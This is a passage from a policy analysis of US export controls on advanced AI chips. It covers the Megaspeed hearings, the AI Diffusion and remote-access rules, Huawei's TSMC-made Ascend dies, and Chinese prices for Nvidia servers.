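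Huang's account of Megaspeed changed slightly between the House and the Senate. He told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate said only that "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that later proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement, because it is about what he believed at the time. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, he replied that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

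Nvidia's beliefs matter because export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. According to Mollman, Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to look at "some of the boxes". Six months later, Nvidia's spokesperson said it had found no evidence of diversion. Both statements can be true, since a closed box isn't evidence either way, but Nvidia clearly had more doubts than its public answer suggested.

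Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang did not give them a number, and they did not learn how many had reached China. McGuire thinks establishing these figures was the most important purpose of the hearings. Nvidia should know what it sold to Megaspeed directly, but would need records from Aivres and other server makers to work out the total. McGuire therefore wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

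Lawmakers from both parties also want to see any warnings about Megaspeed that the Commerce Department sent Nvidia, which could show what the company knew (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

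### Rule, enforcement or vetting

Most of the failures in this case have a likely category, but there is a reasonable objection to nearly every one:

| Failure | Likely category | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A change of owner took Megaspeed outside the headquarters rule | Rule | If people in China still ran the company, the rule already covered it |
| Nvidia certified Megaspeed four days after the change | Seller's vetting | Nvidia may have vetted it earlier, and the new owner was Singaporean on paper |
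| Aivres could buy chips without a licence | Rule | Nvidia could have refused to sell to it, as it now plans to |
| Chinese subsidiaries abroad bought chips in 2025 and 2026 | Government enforcement | BIS had left exporters unsure what the rule was |
| BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it | Government enforcement | The Justice Department was running a criminal investigation |
| Nvidia could not locate 50,000 processors | Seller's vetting and government enforcement | They may never have gone to China |

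Whether the Megaspeed case shows a weak rule or weak enforcement depends mainly on who controlled the company. If it was a genuine Singapore company, its imports were lawful, and perfect enforcement could have kept at most the 50,000 missing processors from reaching China. Only a stricter rule would have stopped Alibaba from renting the other 86,000. If Megaspeed was secretly run from China, every shipment after 17 November 2023 needed a licence. The existing rule would then have been enough to stop all 136,000, and the failure would lie with the companies and officials who treated Megaspeed as Singaporean because of its address.

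## Licences for third countries: the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government has twice written rules that would limit Megaspeed's business even if the company were genuinely Singaporean. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import, but the next administration dropped it after four months without enforcing it. The second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Before then, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of perhaps 1 million H100 chips abroad, mostly legally. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

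### A cap for each country

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Companies headquartered there could buy advanced chips with few limits. The bottom tier was the countries already under the strictest controls, including China and Russia. Every other country was in the middle tier and faced a cap on advanced chips.

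*Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, puts the cap on each middle-tier country's chip imports between 2025 and 2027 at a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much by aligning its own chip controls with America's. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards the cap.

A cap works even if nobody knows who the buyers really are. BIS would mainly have had to add up the shipments to each country. In the Super Micro case, a single company in Southeast Asia bought servers that Epoch AI estimates at 141,000 H100e. No Southeast Asian country was in the top tier, so that company's whole home country would have been limited to 50,000 over three years. A shipment to Malaysia counts towards the Malaysian total even if false documents disguise the buyer. Smugglers could still have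 spread their orders across several countries, but Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together would have had room for only 200,000 H100e.

The caps had one large exception. American cloud companies, and others based in the top tier, could apply for US government vetting and then build data centres in middle-tier countries without using up the local cap. Officials would have had to check a few very large companies closely instead of thousands of small buyers. For certain sales within the top tier, the rule relied on a required certificate in which the buyer promised not to pass the chips on to other countries or rent them out there over a network. Once the shipments passed a TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate in advance.

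A cap restricts honest buyers as well as smugglers. Switzerland had the same limit as Saudi Arabia, only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and Rhodium Group noted that a middle-tier country had no way to move up. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from America's partners and allies. Chip companies stood to lose sales in countries where nobody suspected the customers of smuggling. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of middle-tier countries.

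Exporters never had to comply with the caps. BIS had given them until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, and announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but for the next 18 months no American cap limited how many chips a country like Malaysia could import. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

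### Renting chips abroad

Southeast Asia was building data centres very quickly. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted capacity has grown from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. Many of the customers were Chinese, and most of them broke no American law, because the data centre bought the chips lawfully and kept them while the customer only sent it work over the network. The article lists three ways a customer could still get into trouble: renting while on the Entity List, hiding behind a shell company, or having the chips shipped to China.

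BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions on remote use to its chip licences, but it had not historically done so (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie, a Washington think tank, suggests that the omission may have been partly deliberate, because renting computing power to Chinese companies lets the US government watch what they are doing, earns money for American cloud providers and leaves the government the option of cutting off access later.

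The first of those benefits is doubtful. If cloud providers track how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, they do not appear to share the figure with the US government (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). The government presumably knows even less about rentals from Malaysian or British providers.

Some of the known rentals are very large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle, as well as Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One deal gives Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each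 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, as other Blackwell chips are, that is about 15,000 H100e.

A case in Thailand got the most political attention. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had used a GB300 cluster there to train its Kimi K3 model and was trying to get around US export controls. This is an allegation, and if Moonshot rented the cluster openly, it probably broke no export rule then in force. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that US officials had begun mapping how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas.

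### How much they rent

Nobody has a direct count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none of them would answer. The published estimates therefore depend on press reports, tender documents and assumptions:

| Estimate | H100e | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | Rentals that journalists and companies have reported |
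| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Simulation using a range for each known project, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1 million | Part of a forecast of all the compute available to China |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | The same forecast |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | All the compute that cloud companies could rent to anyone |

To get the upper bound, King starts with the about 20 million H100e that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. A closer look at smaller buyers lowers the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could be renting all of that only if nobody else were renting any, so King considers a figure near 670,000 much more likely if the press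 reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk used the same kind of Monte Carlo simulation as it had for smuggling. It set a range for each known cluster, with narrower ranges for sites with confirmed chip counts. The ByteDance and Oracle site was the largest source of uncertainty. ChinaTalk then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported rentals. The multiplier is a judgement, much like Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling.

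The IFP figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. IFP expects the total compute available to China to rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, so the rented share would grow from under a quarter to almost a third.

The three sources agree on roughly 1 million H100e of rented compute, but this is weaker support than it looks because King and ChinaTalk both rely on reporting about the same few projects. King and ChinaTalk also disagree about how much that would add to China's domestic compute. ChinaTalk's figure would add 56 percent to its domestic estimate of 1.8 million H100e, while King says 1 million would add at least 80 percent, which implies a smaller domestic total.

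Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that 32 percent of operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The tenants of nearly a third of the capacity are unidentified, and if all of them were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. These percentages can't be converted into H100e because they measure whole data centres, not the AI chips inside them.

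Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this compute for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk argues that it probably does. Delays between the chips in a cluster can ruin a training run, but those chips sit in the same building. The engineers in China only have to send instructions and receive results, so a few extra milliseconds make little difference. A reader made a similar objection under the ChinaTalk article and suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

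People in the industry also told Caijing that many Chinese companies train models in overseas data centres, where they can get the best chips, and run the finished models at home, which is the opposite of what ChinaTalk expects. Garcia Herrero likewise expects China to lose mainly training capacity under the new rule. If so, arithmetic speed is a fair measure of rented compute, though not of the H20s that Chinese companies bought mainly for their memory.

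### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 12 November Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were asking data-centre operators abroad to reserve capacity for them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters's three unnamed sources said the companies feared that Congress would now pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had approved by 369 votes to 22 in January. The administration acted before Congress did, with a rule that took effect a week after the Reuters report.

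BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS, which has to administer the rule, also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. This is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that BIS itself had written every earlier BIS rule they had seen.

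The main requirement applies worldwide. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them, or 95 servers of eight, reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 39,500, so about 300 are enough. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had 2.7 times the threshold TPP, and Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia would have about 20 times.

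The limit still applies if an operator spreads a cluster across several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Unconnected sites can each rent out just under 12 million TPP without a licence. But supplying 1 million H100e that way would take more than 1,300 sites, and small, separate batches of chips are of little use for training a large model.

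The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, but a data centre may take on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers this too, because a change to a restricted use counts as a new transfer that needs its own licence. Building an American chip into a foreign server does not avoid the licence requirement either, because the rule lacks the exemption that export law gives many foreign products with a small amount of American content.

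Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This seems to put their supply of new chips at risk more than the service itself, so an operator with a profitable lease and no plans to expand might continue without a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments were legal. BIS's guidance in May had let bona fide operators keep using their chips.

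Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, which could matter a lot for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance can truthfully say that it needs many chips to choose videos for its users, but the same chips can train a language model at night. A licence official couldn't tell from the order which use was planned.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Companies headquartered in the United States are excluded if the supplier files regular reports (monthly, according to Stan). The exclusion doesn't seem to cover the worldwide requirement. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia for its own use without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba there.

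The Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both favour American cloud companies over local ones. The Diffusion Rule's cap would have limited the number of chips in Malaysia regardless of who used them. Under the November rule, Malaysia can have as many chips as officials will license, but access depends much more on who rents them.

### The first weeks

Governments in the region responded quickly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported the day after the press release that Singapore had begun studying the details. Two days later Malaysia told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The order went to 117 approved projects, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Malaysia has attracted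 nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from defying Washington or from turning away its Chinese customers.

On 25 November Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres were trying to sell capacity meant for Chinese customers to American ones. Its source was Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for AI compute and tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Jain said operators in Asia who had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies had "excess capacity". Liquid Compute's index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 had fallen 7 percent in a month, though part of that month was before the rule.

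This is weak evidence of a large effect. Jain named no buyers or sellers, and his company would benefit from a busier market in spare capacity. The report came out six days after the rule took effect, when existing tenants still had 12 weeks to leave or get a licence. Any surplus at that point probably came from customers who left early, or from new capacity that operators no longer expected to fill. New orders for B300s were still taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which doesn't suggest a global surplus of chips.

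If American customers take over the capacity, the rule will have moved compute from Chinese users to others without leaving chips idle, which is close to what its supporters want. Garcia Herrero suggests tracking whether this happens, along with cancelled leases, Malaysia's server imports and the number of licences Washington grants for Chinese tenants. The Nscale deal should be an early test, because a British company supplying Tencent in Indonesia appears to need permission under both parts of the rule.

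### Who will check the tenants

The rule makes the supplier responsible for knowing who will use the chips, but the supplier can be several steps away from that user. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which leases space and machines to a cloud company, which rents them to its own customers. When Nvidia sells the chips, the final customers may not have signed a contract yet. The operator becomes responsible for later changes, but a Malaysian operator has less to fear from an American court than Nvidia does.

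A Chinese company can also rent compute through a front company in Singapore, which signs the lease, pays the bills and gives the passwords to the Chinese company's engineers in Shenzhen. Megaspeed's ownership remains in dispute more than two years after the Commerce Department began investigating it, and an ordinary data centre has no power to search a customer's records. IAPS has called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent compute, according to ServerNews. The Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" rule in January 2024, similar to the checks that banks make before they open an account. In 2026, ChinaTalk was still asking Congress or the Commerce Department to put it into effect.

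The biggest rentals, which make up most of the known compute, should be the easiest to detect. A tenant who wants 15,000 H100e needs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can raise. If an unknown Singapore firm has that much money and no product of its own, the operator should suspect that it is acting for somebody else, and export law doesn't protect a seller who ignores obvious signs. Smaller rentals, perhaps of 1,000 or 2,000 chips at a time, would be harder to find.

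The US government is also trying to make other governments do some of the checking. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and additions to the Entity List under the rule. Malaysian inspectors, for example, can enter a Malaysian data centre without waiting for one of BIS's few overseas agents. It is less certain how thoroughly they will inspect, because they would be putting investment in their own country at risk.

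BIS will also have to review chip exports to five more countries and applications from data centres with Chinese tenants, and the approval of New Matrix suggests that its reviews can be superficial. Officials can at least refuse a doubtful buyer before any chips leave, which they could not do with most sales to Southeast Asia in 2025.

### Closed, or left to enforcement

Before November 2026, only a new rule could have restricted legal rentals, so the analysts who emphasise the content of the rules were right about remote access. The November 2026 rule's threshold is low enough that very little large-scale renting abroad is still legal without a licence or an exemption.

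The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has few tools for restricting remote access to chips inside the United States, so a Chinese customer who loses rented capacity in Malaysia might look for it in Texas instead. The Remote Access Security Act might prevent this.

Licensing policy could also reopen remote access for Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, considers a scenario in which President Trump strikes a deal with Beijing and directs Chinese demand to large American cloud companies. China's control of rare earths gives it leverage, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. By contrast, Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, reported that lawmakers in Congress wanted several more export-control measures in the annual defence bill.

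Rhodium Group's other scenario combines strict enforcement on remote access and smuggling with an end to H200 licences. Rhodium estimates that these measures together would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times the compute available to Chinese companies to 12 times, which implies that China would lose about half of its compute. By 2030 the lead would be between 5 and 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself.

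Remote access would account for a good part of that change, but only if the rule works. Suppose IFP's forecast for 2027 is applied to Rhodium Group's starting point. If China lost all 2.8 million H100e of rented compute, it would have 6 million of its 8.8 million left, and the American lead would grow from sixfold to almost ninefold. If licences, exemptions and hidden tenants preserved half of the rentals, the lead would be only about sevenfold. These figures are rough because the two organisations built their forecasts separately, but the difference between the two outcomes now depends mainly on licensing and enforcement.

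Enforcers can stop remote access more easily than smuggling once they discover it. A data centre can cut off a hidden tenant the same day, and the tenant would keep only the models it had already trained and copied home. A smuggled chip in Shanghai keeps working even after prosecutors find the smuggler.

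## Huawei processors made by TSMC

Huawei designs its own AI processors, the Ascend series. In 2023 and 2024, it got millions of the chips used in them from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but TSMC thought it was making the chips for a different customer. By published estimates, Huawei gained roughly as much computing power this way as smugglers brought into China in Nvidia chips by the end of 2025.

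### An order under another name

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC kept making Huawei-designed chips in Taiwan. In 2020, Washington therefore also blocked Huawei from getting chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. TSMC then stopped taking new Huawei orders (Fortune, 2024). Every advanced foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) relies on American tools, so Huawei no longer had a lawful foreign source of advanced chips.

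Huawei got around the ban by giving its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed the blueprints to TSMC, according to TechSpot. TSMC printed many copies of the design on silicon wafers and cut the wafers into pieces called dies. Sophgo ordered the wafers, worth roughly $500 million, as if they were for its own products, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026).

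In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips usable for AI that were made with 7-nanometre or more advanced technology, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

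For much of this period, the orders broke both the ban on supplying Huawei and the rule on chip performance. A single die performs at least 320 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,100, just over the 4,800 threshold that applied from November 2023.

### How much compute Huawei gained

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis estimates the number at more than 2.9 million.

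Huawei's newer processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies. CSIS expected about 750,000 finished 910Cs, as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports, which implies that about a quarter would be lost in assembly. A 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as 0.79 H100e. If Huawei used every die in 910Cs and lost the same share in both cases, the estimates work out like this:

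| | CSIS | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Finished 910Cs | 750,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Compute | about 590,000 H100e | about 860,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled Nvidia chips falls between the two totals. It doesn't include these dies because analysts usually count Ascend processors as Chinese-made.

Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on the TSMC stockpile. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so 2.9 million dies would have been enough for most or all of these processors.

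The H100e figures probably overstate how useful the processors are. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, and Wccftech reports that DeepSeek thought Huawei's chips and software were years away from being a viable alternative.

### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). A $1 billion fine would be the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the wafers, and would be unusually harsh. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, paid $300 million for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, a penalty of about 27 percent of their value.

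No penalty has been announced. In a December 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its chair, John Moolenaar, praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". But in his August 2026 letter, he still called the $1 billion penalty "potential", almost two years after TechInsights found the die.

TSMC may argue that Sophgo deceived it. That defence is reasonable if the orders gave it no reason for suspicion, but a foundry that makes millions of large dies for a little-known designer has good reason to ask who they are for.

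### Making the foundry assume the worst

In October 2023, BIS had tried to help foundries recognise such orders by telling them that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory very probably needed a licence. BIS (2025) later explained that this was not enough, because some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could forbid the foundry from looking at the design file, and even with the file it is hard to tell how fast a chip will be.

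Huawei's die probably had fewer than 50 billion transistors. 3DTested gives its area as 665 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes with 7-nanometre technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's die would have about 44 billion.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with its foundry due diligence rule. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip (a processor rather than a memory chip) made with 16-nanometre or finer technology is a restricted AI chip. They need a licence to ship it unless they can overcome the presumption. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* summarises the three ways to do so:

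1. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies how many transistors the finished product has.
3. A packaging company approved by BIS does the same.

The transistor limit is normally 30 billion (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*), and Huawei's die would have been well over it. A foundry always knows which technology it used, and the companies that make and package a chip can together establish its transistor count. A front company can easily lie about a chip's speed or final user, but it is much harder to lie about the technology or transistor count.

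BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as "authorised" without approval if they gave the foundry information about themselves, which it reported to BIS every quarter. From April 2026 they would also have had to apply for full approval, but that month BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications.

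### A rule without its licence requirement

The foundry rule specified which chips companies should treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left foundries unsure whether they still needed licences for customers outside China.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a "foundry loophole" in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which draws partly on posts by McGuire. She argued that the foundry rule works only if BIS actively enforces the licence requirement behind it, and that companies like TSMC could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break the rules. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that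 BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. That requirement matters because a foundry deceived by a front company won't know it is breaking the law.

Moolenaar, a Republican, shared the concern but thought foundries, including TSMC, had kept following the rule. If he is right, few or no chips may have gotten through the gap. Neither letter identifies a specific case of diversion since January 2025, but that is only mildly reassuring, because Sophgo's orders also went unnoticed until a private laboratory took a processor apart.

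BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access. It no longer accepts a transistor count for chips from designers that are located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers must now be approved or authorised, or the foundry needs a licence. Companies headquartered in China can't be approved, so the foundry seems to need a licence even for their advanced phone processors.

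이 explains that the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips split into pieces below the transistor limit. The change also burdens honest small designers that relied on transistor counts because they had no approval, as well as the foundries and packaging companies that work for them. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean.

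A front company in South Korea or Germany could still rely on a transistor count if it hid its Chinese owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires foundries to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but the Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to find out who controls a company.

### Why the ban failed

The TSMC case supports the view that enforcement matters more than the content of the rules. The 2020 ban was already about as strict as a rule can be, and a stricter one would not have stopped an order placed in someone else's name. BIS could have found the dies sooner by buying an Ascend processor and paying a laboratory to open it. TechInsights discovered the scheme by opening one.

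However, the remedy was a new rule that made a few foundries responsible for proving that their chips were harmless, so BIS did not need hundreds of inspectors in Taiwan. The rule mostly makes illegal orders more likely to fail, though it also requires licences for some harmless chips. It works well because only a few companies can make advanced chips. A similar rule would be much harder to apply to the thousands of companies that resell finished servers.

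TSMC was already forbidden to make Huawei's chip, and the 50-billion mark was only a guide to which chips foundries should check. Analysts who think the content of the rules matters more than enforcement could still argue that the mark was badly drafted. They would be partly right, since a lower mark would probably have drawn attention to Huawei's die.

### What China can make without TSMC

Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry, for new dies. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, so a few percent of that capacity would yield more than a million. It thinks the bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies can't yet make enough of this memory.

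SemiAnalysis estimates that about 13 million memory stacks had entered China by September 2025, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this is enough for about 1.6 million processors, or 1.3 million H100e. BIS did not restrict exports of the memory to China until December 2024, so Huawei could presumably buy much of this stockpile legally. The Ascend processors therefore resulted from both weak checks on the dies and a late rule on the memory.

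Estimates of China's output in 2026 differ widely. McGuire's figures imply about 400,000 H100e for the whole country. When the White House decided to allow H200 sales, it reportedly considered an estimate that Huawei's capacity for the 910C alone would rise to "a few million". Even 2 million 910Cs would equal 1.6 million H100e, four times McGuire's figure.

The higher estimate is hard to believe because it would require so much memory. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million memory stacks, more than SemiAnalysis thinks China had imported in total, and Huawei had already used many of those by the end of 2025. Unless Chinese memory makers have improved much faster than expected or smugglers have brought in millions of stacks, the true figure is probably closer to McGuire's.

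The supply of dies may also be tighter than SemiAnalysis estimates, since its capacity figures come from a model. Moolenaar's December letter cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's production to give Huawei priority. Notebookcheck reports that SMIC still struggles with its 7-nanometre yield, the share of dies that work. If only a third of the large dies on a wafer work, SMIC needs three times as many wafers as it would if they all worked.

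### Controls on memory and machines

BIS's December 2024 rule restricts high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and extends American control to some equipment made abroad. Moolenaar argues that such controls have kept SMIC and CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, from producing the main parts of an AI processor at scale.

These controls also have gaps. In April 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) described new Commerce Department restrictions on equipment for Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry group that was reportedly going to take over some of SMIC's work for Huawei. Commerce had imposed the restrictions by sending letters to American manufacturers, and it was unclear whether every relevant manufacturer had received one or whether the restrictions would extend to more Hua Hong factories. A foundry that can't buy a machine from one supplier may still get it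 from another, perhaps in Japan or the Netherlands.

The MATCH Act, a pending bill in Congress, would tighten equipment controls and press allied governments to adopt similar ones. Supporters also want to close gaps in the servicing rules that let Chinese factories keep restricted machines running after buying them.

Equipment controls rely on both rules and enforcement, but they are easier to enforce than controls on finished chips because an advanced chipmaking machine can be as large as a bus and needs regular parts and engineers from its manufacturer. A smuggler can't disguise it as ordinary cargo, and the manufacturer can stop servicing it if it turns up in an unauthorized factory. High-bandwidth memory is much easier to smuggle because the stacks are tiny.

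### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

ITIF and others argue that American controls created the industry they were supposed to hold back. Before the 2020 ban, Huawei could order from TSMC, so it had little reason to help SMIC. After the ban, SMIC made Huawei's phone processors, so it could practise on a die of about 107 square millimetres before attempting the Ascend's die, which is 665 square millimetres. Huawei is also building its own factories. Chinese companies might have spent much less on domestic chips if they could have kept buying the best foreign ones.

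The controls probably strengthened Beijing's motive to become self-sufficient in chips, but that was already a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015. The controls also took away much of what Chinese factories needed. Three or four years after the ban, Huawei still went back to TSMC for its most important AI chip, at the risk of exposing Sophgo. TechInsights later found parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, which indicates that China's chip industry could not yet replace foreign suppliers.

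The illegal dies may have helped Huawei more than the ban did. They gave it over a million processors to sell while SMIC was still learning to make large dies, and Huawei's customers started adapting their software to Ascend chips.

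## What Nvidia servers cost in China, 2025 to 2026

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. A year later sellers were asking around 20 million, while the American price had risen by only about a fifth. US rules barred the B300 from China throughout, so these prices are some of the best evidence of what enforcement can do without a change in the rules.

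### Why the price gap measures access

If nobody enforced the ban, a trader could buy a server in California, ship it to Shenzhen and sell it for slightly more than it cost. Competition between traders would keep the Chinese price close to the American one. Enforcement widens the gap because smugglers have to pay for front companies and middlemen, cover the loss of some shipments, and pay people enough to risk prison.

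The Chinese price divided by the American price therefore shows roughly how hard the server is to get in China. This ratio is mostly unaffected by anything that makes servers more expensive everywhere. It probably understates the difficulty a little, because Nvidia refuses to support or repair smuggled servers, which makes them worth less to a buyer.

### From 4 million yuan to 20 million

On 30 April 2026, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reported that the server's price had risen to about 7 million yuan from about 4 million in late 2025. Both prices come from four industry sources who spoke to Reuters. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the full article, gives American prices of around $500,000 and $550,000 for the same two dates.

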